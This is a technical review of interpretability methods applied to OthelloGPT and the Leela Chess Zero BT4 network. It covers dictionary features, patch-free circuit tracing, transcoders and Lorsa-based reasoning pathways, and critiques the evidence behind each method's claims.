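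The scores fit this explanation. The two highest in layer 2, 0.950 and 0.948, are both at corners, where "stable" means "occupied". Feature 917 has the second of these, and its scores at the next five squares along one edge are 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85. A simple detector of a filled corner would produce the same decline, since the label spreads along the edge from the corner. Feature 349 in layer 4 passes the paper's threshold of 0.8 on 26 squares, some on each of the four edges. It could be tracking how full the edges are, or how late it is in the game.

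The paper warns that its stability features vary between random starts and may combine simpler facts, such as filled corners or edges. It also treats following feature 349 from layer 4 to layer 6 as an advantage over probes. But if each layer has its own dictionary, the same number in two layers need not refer to the same direction, so tracking the feature would require comparing the directions themselves.

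Most importantly, the paper had stability labels but did not train a probe on them. Earlier probes of OthelloGPT had missed stability only because nobody had labelled it and probed for it. The obvious test is to compare the best feature with a probe trained on the new labels. On other labelled properties of the Othello board, probes beat the best feature by a wide margin.

### Using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts

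Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general argument for why dictionaries may still be worth training. They distinguish using SAEs to act on known concepts from using them to discover unknown ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question at hand, even if it is familiar.

Peng and colleagues draw on evidence from language models, where two large evaluations found that SAEs did no better than simple baselines when the concept was specified in advance. In the first, which covered 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat classifiers trained directly on the activations. In the second, prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than SAE features for making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues explain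 the first result by noting that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the activations it was made from.

In the successes they cite, researchers did not have to choose a concept in advance. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and described those features in words. Human raters found the resulting hypotheses more helpful than those from other methods. In another study, a feature for "rabbit" was active in a language model after it wrote the first line of a rhyming couplet, well before it ended the second line with that word. Editing the model's activations gave further support to the idea that it had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" would probably have found this too, but only if someone had thought to train one.

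Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept and test the concept without the feature. The test still works if the feature misses half of the cases, whereas a detector or an edit built on that feature would work less well.

When a dictionary feature suggests a new concept, the concept is easier to test in games than in language. Labelling a concept in language usually takes a person or another language model, and both make mistakes. In chess or Othello, a researcher can write a program that computes the concept exactly, train a probe on the result, and edit the network along the probe's direction. Karvonen and colleagues found small examples of such concepts in chess, with features that detect blocked checks and rooks attacking queens, neither of which was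 on their list of properties. However, someone has to be able to name the concept a feature suggests, and many features in the later layers of Zhang's Othello model had no rule simple enough to understand.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have a comparative advantage in discovering unknown concepts. They do not claim that SAEs are useless for acting on known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider that the more important problem. A fair test of their thesis has to include other ways of finding concepts without labels. In games, the strongest alternative is the network's own neurons, many of which match board properties or simple rules. Researchers have also extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero without an SAE.

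A game would allow a blind test. Organisers would choose facts that the network is known to represent, such as flipped discs in Othello or the right to capture en passant in chess, and hide the list from the participants. One group would search dictionary features, another would search MLP neurons, and a third would train probes on thousands of labels generated from the rules. Each group would have the same time to name as many concepts as possible. A program would then compute each named concept on new games, and edits would test whether the network uses it.

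The argument would fail for that game if the dictionary group named no more of the hidden facts than the others did. It would also be in doubt if a dictionary for an untrained network yielded as many concepts that passed the test on new games as one for the trained network, because the concepts would then be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. A low coverage score would not refute the argument, since coverage measures how well features match a list researchers already have.

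## Tracing Othello moves through dictionary features

A dictionary shows which features are active in one layer, but not how the network computed them from earlier moves. Researchers study this by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected components in the network that accounts for one behaviour, such as predicting a particular legal move.

### Circuits of heads and circuits of features

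*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a circuit of attention heads. The token for each move gives the square a player has just taken, and some heads in layer 0 pass this information on to later moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the network used this circuit across 50 test games, although nobody checked whether it also used other routes.

Researchers usually find such circuits with activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace one component's activation with its value from another input, and rerun the rest of the network. If the prediction changes, the component contributed to it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, describes two problems with this method. Finding one important neuron among 1,000 takes 1,000 runs, and later components sometimes compensate for the change,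 so an important component can look unimportant.

A feature circuit consists of dictionary features, each at a particular move, and connections that show how much each feature adds to the activation of a later one. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced such circuits in an Othello transformer without patching. They trained their own network on about a billion games. It has 6 layers, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the original OthelloGPT. Its accuracy is 99.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original.

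### Splitting the residual stream into features

He and colleagues trained dictionaries on the token embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP layer. The residual stream at any point is the sum of the outputs written so far, so replacing each one with its reconstruction turns the whole stream into a sum of features:

**x** ≈ Σₖ wₖ**d**ₖ

Here wₖ is the strength of feature *k* and **d**ₖ is its direction. The sum covers the active features of all earlier dictionaries, and the formula leaves out the constants for simplicity.

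Dictionaries for the residual stream would make tracing harder. Separate dictionaries before and after a layer describe the stream with different features, so subtracting one description from the other does not show what the layer added. He and colleagues also decided against training a dictionary on the MLP's hidden neurons, because it would need many more parameters and might contain directions that the layer's output matrix erases.

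### Tracing through attention

An attention head gives each earlier move a weight, then copies information from those moves through fixed matrices. If the weights are taken as given, the copying is linear. The contribution of feature *k* at move *j* to an attention feature Y at move *i*, through one head, is

Aᵢⱼ × wₖ × (**e**_Y · W_O W_V **d**ₖ).

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, W_V and W_O are the head's matrices, and **e**_Y is the encoder's vector for feature Y. If the weight is 0.4, the feature's strength is 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the contribution is 0.6. The sum of the contributions from all heads, moves and features is Y's activation before the ReLU, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error. The network rescales the residual stream before each layer, and He and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant too.

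A head's attention weights come from scores, which it computes for each pair of moves by multiplying their residual streams together through another pair of matrices. Since both streams are sums of features, each score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each move. He and colleagues used this to trace why a head in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. The pairs that contributed most combined features indicating that one move was White's with features indicating that the other was Black's. These features included the vectors that encode a move's place in the sequence, which usually reveals the colour because the players take turns.

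This explains a score but not the final weight, because softmax turns all of a head's scores into weights that sum to 1. If two moves have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. If a third move also scores 2, the first gets only 47 per cent, although its score and the explanation for it have not changed. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Taking the attention weights as given probably leaves less unexplained in Othello than in language. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar measured the attention patterns of the larger OthelloGPT over 200 games and found them almost constant, with an average variance of 0.0007. If the small network behaves similarly, its attention patterns depend little on which squares the players chose.

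### Approximate direct contribution

MLP layers are harder to trace because every neuron is nonlinear. He and colleagues write a neuron's output as u × σ(u), where *u* is its input and σ(u) acts as a gate. For a ReLU, the gate is 1 when *u* is positive and 0 otherwise. The input *u* is a sum over features, so once the gate is fixed at its value for the current position, the output splits over the same features. The approximate direct contribution of feature *k* to an MLP feature Y is

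**e**_Y · W_out[(W_in wₖ**d**ₖ) × σ(W_in **x**)],

where W_in and W_out are the layer's input and output matrices and the multiplication by σ is done neuron by neuron.

A neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, is active only when both are 1. With the gate open, the method attributes 1 to *a*, 1 to *b* and −1 to the constant, which sum to the true output of 1. Removing either input would switch the neuron off, so patching also shows that both matter.

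The method does badly when an input acts by switching a neuron off. Suppose a feature's strength is 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), so it is active if *a* or *b* is 1. When only *a* is 1, the neuron is off and its gate is 0, so the method attributes the feature's activation entirely to the constant. Patching would find *a*, because removing it turns the neuron on and the feature off. When both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so patching misses both. He and colleagues found a feature in layer 4 whose main contributors, by their method, were the constants of two dictionaries, and they suspect it computes an "or" like this.

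### From three moves to a patch of the board

To find a circuit, He and colleagues ran the network on a randomly chosen game and traced feature 474, the most active feature in layer 2's attention dictionary at move 8. White had just played b-4 (row b, column 4), which enclosed Black's disc on c-3 between the new disc and White's disc on d-2 and turned it white. White's discs count as "mine" at this move.

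Feature 474 represents six squares near the middle of the board. Its three largest contributors are MLP features from layer 1, each at a different move.

| Move | Layer 1 feature | What it represents at that move | What feature 474 represents at move 8 | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (White) | 179 | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine | 5 |
| 7 (Black) | 755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's | 2 |
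| 8 (White) | 379 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | c-3 and d-4 are mine | 5 |

Head 5 appears to attend to moves by the player whose turn it is at move 8, and head 2 to the opponent's moves. Ownership therefore stays the same through head 5 and reverses through head 2. In each of the three cases, the main head accounted for 105 to 113 per cent of the contribution, and the other heads for almost none.

He and colleagues then traced how feature 379 came to represent the captured disc on c-3. Its three largest contributors were attention features from layer 0, which had retrieved the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8 along a diagonal (white on d-2, black on c-3 and white on b-4). They conclude that the MLP in layer 1 computes an "and", so that a disc counts as flipped when it lies between two of the other colour.

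The evidence for attributing the colours to particular heads in layer 0 is thin. Head 7 contributed to all three features, and head 6 also contributed to one. Head 7 retrieved both white and black discs, so its involvement alone cannot determine who owns which disc. Each move's position in the sequence could supply the colour.

The traced circuit connects three moves to a patch of the board but does not extend to the network's prediction. He et al. did find features in the last MLP layer that indicate legal moves, such as "b-3 is legal", and these directly raise the network's score for the corresponding move.

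The circuit also shows how a transformer can track a game without replaying it. Replaying takes one step per move, up to 60 in total, but Anthropic notes that a transformer with *L* layers has only about 2*L* steps, or 12 for this network. The circuit instead combines partial boards from earlier moves and corrects them for the latest flips. He and colleagues suggest that some illegal predictions occur when an outdated board from an earlier move outweighs the correction, but they did not test this.

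### What tracing without patching gains

He et al. claim that their method takes less computation than patching and doesn't require running the network on artificial activations. The computational saving depends on the type of patching. If a feature has 1,000 possible contributors, ordinary patching needs 1,000 runs of the whole network. Direct patching, which removes one contributor at a time and recomputes only the layer that contains the target feature, needs 1,000 runs of that layer. In the paper's own comparison, the computation required by the new method grows at the same rate as for direct patching. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, takes one forward and one backward pass but is sometimes inaccurate.

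The second, more distinctive advantage of tracing is that it uses only the activations of the actual game. Patching requires a replacement value, such as zero, an average, or the value from a contrasting game, and the result may be a combination of activations that never occurs in real play. He and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement seldom matters for dictionary features, because a sparse feature is usually inactive and its average is therefore close to zero. But their own dictionaries are not very sparse. About 75 per cent of the 1,024 features in each one never activate, which leaves roughly 250. By Anthropic's account, 60 to 100 of these are active at a time. A typical one is therefore active in a quarter to two fifths of positions, and its average may be well above zero.

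### How well the evidence supports the circuits

He and colleagues tested approximate direct contribution against direct patching on ten random games. For the three most active features of each MLP layer, 180 in all, they listed the five largest contributors according to each method. The average overlap (shared contributors divided by all contributors on either list) was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four items have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four out of five. The agreement is good for one step through an MLP, but a circuit with several MLP layers repeats the approximation at each one.

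The reconstruction error is nearly zero, so the features lose little of the network's information. The error is low partly because the sparsity penalty is weak, and He and colleagues suspect they set it too low. They estimate that about 1,000 features are active in a single residual stream, so any trace has to leave out most of them. Feature 474's three main contributors account for only a small share of its activation. He and colleagues say that most of the other contributors have the same or a similar meaning, but they give no figures.

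Anthropic's main concern is that, in its experience, features in dictionaries with this many active at once tend to have several meanings when weakly active. He and colleagues described each feature from the 2,048 inputs, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. For a feature active in a quarter of positions, that is less than 1 per cent of the inputs that activate it. A label such as "c-3 is mine" may therefore be wrong for the weaker activations that a trace passes through.

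The weakest point is that the paper reports no interventions on the circuits themselves, such as testing whether removing one of the three layer 0 features switches off feature 379, or whether changing feature 379 changes the predicted moves. If feature 379 computes an "and", it should be inactive in positions where only two of its three conditions hold. A simple weighted sum could give the same three contributors in the one game that He and colleagues traced.

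Other work on OthelloGPT gives reason to doubt that clean examples generalise. Maar had two examples in which a single neuron caused a disc to register as flipped. He then matched neurons to flipping rules and, for each move, kept the activations of neurons with a relevant rule and replaced all others with their averages. If the matched neurons explained flipping, they should still have flipped the correct discs. The result was no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. Maar warns that his code may contain a bug.

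*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes a rule in the first two layers that is looser than an "and" of colours. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, so it is wrong when one of them is "mine". Later layers correct the mistake. The circuit for c-3 might use a similar shortcut that happened to work at move 8.

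The attention part of He and colleagues' account has better support. Maar proposed that heads in OthelloGPT copy each disc's colour from previous moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. He kept only the parts of the residual stream that represent "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average activation, then compared the resulting attention output with the real one. Over 64,000 games, probes gave the same colour from both outputs for 81.8 per cent of occupied squares, although Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation. OthelloGPT is much larger than the network He and colleagues studied, so the similar findings suggest that both networks learned a similar way of carrying information about the board from one move to the next.

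### Transcoders and neurons as alternatives

Later work used transcoders instead of approximate direct contribution. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing through an MLP gives either huge circuits or results that hold only for one input. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, so tracing can bypass the neurons.

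He's team used the same idea in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which traces circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. With a transcoder, the weight of the connection from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's direction and the later feature's encoder vector. This weight is the same for every input, whereas the weight under approximate direct contribution changes with the gates. In Othello, a researcher could calculate how strongly "White just played b-4" promotes "c-3 is flipped" without running a game, though the total contribution would still depend on which features are active.

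Ge and colleagues also included each reconstruction error in the circuit as an uninterpretable starting point, and their method removes these errors before looking for the important features. Tracing a circuit takes one forward and one backward pass. On a well-studied task that involves completing sentences with the right name, the feature circuits closely agreed with attention-head circuits found in earlier work. The tracing calculations are exact for the transcoder, but the transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces.

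Zhang calls complete circuit tracing in Othello an open challenge, since a circuit can't be clearer than the features that make it up. Zhang's transcoders for a 6×6 model had few features with near-perfect rules in later layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies a related approach, which also replaces the attention layers, to chess.

Some recent circuit results cast doubt on whether transcoders are needed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features in language models are close copies of neurons, and that lightly processed neuron activations are about as easy to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neurons do about as well as SAE features for finding circuits. These findings fit OthelloGPT, where hundreds of neurons match simple rules. The network's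 accuracy stayed high when Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the outputs of their decision trees, but dropped sharply when the neurons were removed or fixed at their averages.

These neurons can also be used to check feature circuits. Approximate direct contribution is a sum over neurons, so a researcher can list the neurons that carry each connection. Singh and colleagues' software lists the neurons whose rules match a given pattern of discs. If the two lists agreed for many patterns in the same network, a method that uses no dictionary would support the feature circuit. The test would have to include negative contributions, because *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that removing pattern neurons in the last MLP layer raised the probability of the matching move by 15 per cent on average. A trace that follows only the largest positive contributors would miss this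 effect.

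## Tracing chess tactics through Leela Chess Zero

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin, Zhenyu Jin and colleagues followed the choice of a chess move through all 15 layers of BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network. This is a larger task than tracing the Othello circuits, which connect a few moves to one patch of the board. They trained sparse features for BT4's attention layers as well as its MLPs.

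### A network with one token per square

BT4 receives the position as 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token has a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each layer has 32 attention heads. The network relates one square to another mostly through attention, for example by linking a bishop on d3 to the pawn it attacks on h7. The attention layers include a module called smolgen, which helps them account for the geometry of the board. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50 per cent larger, while reducing throughput by only 10 per cent.

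The policy output scores a move by combining the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the full engine's search visits a move more often if the policy rates it highly or if it leads to a better predicted outcome, and that the engine plays the move with the most visits.

Lin and colleagues studied the policy network without search. It solved 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one, 89.0 per cent of mate-in-three and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles, and won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Part of this strength may come from looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had already found signs that a Leela network represents future moves, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

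### Transcoders and Lorsa

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer. From the MLP's input **x**, it computes feature activations **z** and the approximate output **ŷ**:

**z** = TopK(W_E**x** + **b**_E)

**ŷ** = W_D**z** + **b**_D

Here TopK keeps 30 activations on each square. W_E and W_D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and **b**_E and **b**_D are constants.

For the attention layers they used low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had developed for language models in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa was motivated by attention superposition, the idea that one attention head may do several unrelated jobs and one job may be spread over several heads. About 25 per cent of the units that He and colleagues found in language models were spread over several of the original heads.

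Lorsa uses thousands of small heads, which Lin and colleagues call Lorsa features. Each has its own attention weights, as an ordinary head does, but copies only one number from each square. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the vectors of the 64 squares. For one Lorsa feature,

A = softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d)

vⱼ = **w**_V · **x**ⱼ

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

W_Q and W_K are the matrices that determine attention, *d* is the number of dimensions they use, Aᵢⱼ is the attention from square *i* to square *j*, vⱼ is the number copied from square *j*, and zᵢ is the feature's activation on square *i*. Only the 30 features with the largest activations on a square contribute to the output there, and each adds its activation times its own fixed direction.

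Each term Aᵢⱼvⱼ is the amount that square j contributes to a feature's activation on square i. Suppose a feature on h7 gives attention weights of 0.6 to d3 and 0.4 to g7, and the values copied from those squares are 5 and 0.5. The activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2, and d3 contributes 3 of it. An SAE trained on the output of an attention layer needs an extra calculation across all the heads to get this breakdown. However, the terms do not explain why the attention weight for d3 is high. He et al. also list as a limitation that groups of their Lorsa heads share W_Q and W_K, so heads in a group attend to the same places and may be hard to understand independently.

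Each layer of BT4 has 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features. Lin and colleagues trained them on 800 million tokens (12.5 million positions at 64 tokens each) from human games on Lichess, and kept 100 million tokens for analysis. They started the Lorsa training from the network's own attention matrices and kept the smolgen module. With 30 features active on each square in each of 30 dictionaries, about 57,600 features are active in a single position.

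### Checking the features against chess

Lin and colleagues wrote a rule by hand for each of 21 features they could interpret, and measured how well the rule predicted the squares where the feature was active. They counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum. The table gives eight of the 21.

| Type and layer | Squares that the rule picks out | Precision | Recall |
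|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 0 | An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Lorsa, 5 | Squares that the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Transcoder, 13 | Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Transcoder, 3 | The player's rook or queen, lost to a check that forces the king to move | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Transcoder, 1 | Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
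| Lorsa, 7 | Squares of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| Transcoder, 13 | A pawn whose capture gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| Transcoder, 14 | The square that the network's top move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The feature for opposing knights matches its rule perfectly, but it describes information already in the network's input. Precision is lower for tactics, although 67 per cent is still far above chance for something as rare as a mate threat. Recall is the bigger problem. The last feature in the table is active on fewer than 2 per cent of the squares that satisfy its rule, so its F1 is about 0.03.

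Lin and colleagues suspect that many narrower features share such a job, a pattern known as feature splitting. If so, the label "the square that the top move starts from" is too broad, and the feature probably also depends on something else, such as the type of piece. Lin and colleagues also call the layer 13 feature for queens and rooks a "checkmate target", which is stronger than its rule, since the rule tests only for check.

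The 21 features were hand-picked from about 490,000, so the table shows that some features match chess concepts but not what share of them do. Zhang's study of Othello could give such a share because it fitted a rule to every feature that was active often enough.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored each feature from 1 to 5 on consistency (how uniform its activations look) and complexity (how elaborate the pattern is). They did not know the features' types.

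| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

To keep the comparison blind, the players did not see which squares contributed to each Lorsa activation, which probably lowered Lorsa's score. Transcoder features scored much higher than neurons in BT4, whereas hundreds of neurons in OthelloGPT match simple rules. This difference may be because BT4 has much more to represent. But the paper reports only average scores, not how far the players agreed. It also compares the features with raw neurons, not with the sparsified neurons that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

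### Building a reasoning pathway

For a given position and move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway, a graph of the features that influence the move's probability. They measure influence by steering. If a feature has activation *a* and direction **w**, they change the residual stream **h** at that point to

**h** + α*a***w**

and let the rest of the network run normally. At α = −1 this removes the feature's contribution, and at α = −2 it subtracts the contribution twice. The effect on a move is the change in its probability. The effect on a later feature is the relative change in that feature's activation, so a fall from 5 to 4 counts as −0.2.

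To build the graph, they remove each active feature in turn and keep the 200 with the largest influence on the move. They then remove each of these again to measure its effect on the later ones, and connect two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than a tenth. They also group features with related meanings, as Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* did for language models.

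This method measures effects in the real network, so if removing a feature changes where a later head attends, the measured effect includes that change. The patch-free tracing of Othello circuits missed such changes because it held attention weights fixed. The drawback is that 200 features are about 0.35 per cent of those active, and the rest may matter together even though each has little influence alone.

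### A mate in one that the network underrates

The main example is a position where White can checkmate at once with Qxh7, moving the queen from h3 to capture a pawn. The bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending that square. BT4 assigns Qxh7 a probability of 28.8 per cent. It assigns 35.8 per cent to fxg7, in which a pawn captures the knight with check, and 26.1 per cent to Qxd7, which leads to an exchange of queens.

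Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and attend to d3, the bishop's square. Their directions are similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. When Lin and colleagues set the attention from h7 to d3 to zero in all three, the probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.75 to 23.35 per cent. Steering the three features with α = −2 instead cut it to 0.7 per cent. They conclude that the network uses attention in several layers to carry information about the bishop to h7.

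Cutting the three connections removed only about a fifth of the probability of Qxh7, even though the move is a blunder if the bishop does not protect h7, because the king could then capture the queen. Most of the information must therefore reach the prediction some other way. Other heads may also compensate for the cut. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such compensation in a language model in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

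Lin and colleagues use α = −2 partly to compensate for unedited features that do the same job. But subtracting a contribution twice reverses the original signal instead of only removing information about the bishop. Steering three unrelated features on h7 just as strongly would show how much of the collapse in probability comes from the size of the edit. Removing the bishop from the board would show how far the probability should fall.

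A Lorsa feature in layer 0 marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. In this position it is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there, and the probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent. Four later features on h7, including one for a queen supported along a diagonal, went to zero, and the "checkmate target" feature there fell by 31.5 per cent.

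The effect on the move is large and in the expected direction, which makes this the most convincing of the three findings. The feature's label is less certain, because its printed rule mentions an opposing knight and the feature is active on a knight in this position. If it detects only knights that a rook defends, its absence from h7 reflects the pawn there rather than the gap in the rook's defence. The drops to zero are also hard to interpret, because TopK sets a feature to zero as soon as 30 others exceed it, so a small change can look like a complete loss. Copying the activation to a square unrelated to the mate would test whether the edit is specific.

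Lin and colleagues also examined why the network does not simply choose the mate. Its move probabilities change greatly without White's pawn on g2, even though that pawn is not involved in the mate. Removing the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect.

| | Qxh7 | fxg7 | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Without the pawn on g2 | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
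| Without the feature for the pawn | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

They explain this as "defensive fixation". With the pawn in place, the network treats the queen and king as safe and favours cautious moves. Two more experiments examined how this might work. In the first, removing the pawn feature lowered the activation of a layer 10 feature for queen exchanges by 37 per cent. This queen-exchange feature is stronger when the queen is protected, and steering it with α = −2 raised the probability of Qxh7 by 3.62 percentage points and of Qxd7 by 2.03. In the second, removing the pawn feature moved a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7. Copying this activation to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of fxg7 from 35.78 to 32.58 per cent.

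These two effects are far too small to establish the causal chain that Lin and colleagues claim. Removing the pawn feature raised Qxh7 by about 62 points, and steering the queen-exchange feature reproduced fewer than 4 of them. Their explanation also implies that Qxd7 should have gained, because an unprotected queen would make the network more inclined to move it, but Qxd7 fell from 26.1 to 0.28 per cent.

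A simpler explanation is that the pawn changes which moves are good. It protects White's queen on h3 from Black's queen on d7, so without it White can hardly leave the queen there. The network's raw scores, which it converts into probabilities, fit this explanation. Removing the feature raised the score for Qxh7 from 2.04 to 3.53, but lowered fxg7 from 2.26 to −0.79 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24. The lower scores for fxg7 and Qxd7 would by themselves have raised the probability of Qxh7 to about 72 per cent.

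The original hesitation may therefore have little to do with caution. BT4 learned its policy by predicting how often a search visits each move, and a search that scores only wins, draws and losses gains little by preferring a quick win to a slower one. If fxg7 and Qxd7 also win, splitting the probability among the three moves barely changes the expected result. Evaluating the two alternatives with a strong engine, with and without the pawn, would help decide between these explanations.

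### Other positions

This example is also unusual, because BT4 solved 99.6 per cent of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles that Lin and colleagues tested, missing about 80. Removing the features for the player's own pawns in each of those 80 positions would show whether "defensive fixation" is a common cause of such mistakes or only describes this one.

An appendix describes four more pathways from positions where the network plays well. In one, a knight moves to stop mate on h7, and a Lorsa feature encodes that the knight can defend that square. In another, the network plays a queen check that also prevents the opponent's mate, and the pathway includes a feature for the opposing queen's mating threat.

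The other two positions involve sacrifices. In a mate in two, White sacrifices a knight on g6, and the move's score is influenced by features on h4, where a rook will deliver mate on the next move. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' findings and adds detail about the features involved. In the hardest position, only Ne5 keeps White's advantage, and the network gives it 42.7 per cent. The pathway links the move to opening a file for a rook and to a later queen check on f7, but it has no feature for how White's knights work together.

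Lin and colleagues defend their pruning as principled because it always keeps the most influential features. But that rule does not determine which positions they chose, or which of the 200 features in each pathway they discuss. An experienced player can usually connect a few chosen features to a sensible plan, especially after seeing the best move. In a fairer test, players would read each pathway without seeing the move and guess which move it supports.

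In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder, a related tool, with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Instead of selecting individual features, they showed the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order of features is arbitrary. They report that many of the features are interpretable, including some for forks and pins, and that others make sense only once one sees the squares where they are active. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

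### Do different moves have separate pathways?

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the network's top two moves over many positions. They grouped the positions by the difference between the two moves' probabilities, which is at least 0.8 in "confident" positions and at most 0.2 in "confused" ones. In another group, both moves start from the same square.

Path overlap compares the 100 most influential features for each move, dividing the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. The last column below converts each score to a number of shared features.

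| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Confused | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Same starting square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The other two measures concern how features affect one another. Path cohesion is the average effect of removing one feature in a pathway on the later features in the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average for pairs of features from two different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1 per cent and coupling was 1.8 per cent. Cohesion was higher than coupling in the other groups too.

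Lin and colleagues conclude that the network considers candidate moves in parallel, with largely separate sets of features. The low overlap between these sets gives the conclusion some support, but the comparison between confident and confused positions adds little. If one move leads another by 0.8, the second has a probability of at most 0.1. Lin and colleagues mostly avoid building pathways for moves below 0.25 because noise affects them more, so the low overlap in confident positions may partly reflect noise in the second move's feature list.

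Location is another possible reason for the separation. Most pairs of moves involve different squares, and the policy output reads each move only from its own two squares. Features on the same square can influence each other directly, while features on different squares interact through attention. Two moves could therefore have high cohesion and low coupling because they involve different squares. The higher overlap for moves with the same starting square is consistent with this explanation. Comparing only pairs of features that are equally far apart on the board would separate the two explanations.

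Lin and colleagues calculated the share of the total influence that comes from features on a move's starting and target squares. They found that this share rises with depth and is close to 1 by the last layer. The final value follows almost entirely from the design of the policy output. The gradual rise is more interesting, since the network could have gathered the information from other squares all at once at the very end.

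### The steering factor and the missing replacement test

Lin and colleagues justify α = −1 by testing whether a feature's effect is linear in α. They varied α between −2 and 2 for 10 random features in each of 100 positions, and the correlation between α and the change in the top move's probability averaged 0.96 in absolute value. If effects are proportional to α, the choice of α matters little when ranking features.

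For typical features, the effect is approximately linear in α, but most of these effects are tiny, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. The most important features in the case study behave differently. Removing the feature for the pawn on g2 (α = −1) added about 62 points to the probability of Qxh7, so a linear effect would put the probability at about 152 per cent for α = −2. The test also varied one feature at a time, so it does not cover steering a group of features or copying an activation to another square. Setting α = −1 is still reasonable because it clearly means removing the feature's contribution.

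In every layer, the average length of the reconstruction error is below 0.3 of the average length of the true output, and the explained variance is above 0.6. Explained variance is the more useful measure, because the output may include a large part that is the same for every square, which a dictionary can reproduce with its constants. In the worst layers, up to 40 per cent of the variation in the output is therefore missing from the features. Lorsa does worse than the transcoders in the middle layers, where Lin and colleagues think attention is more complex.

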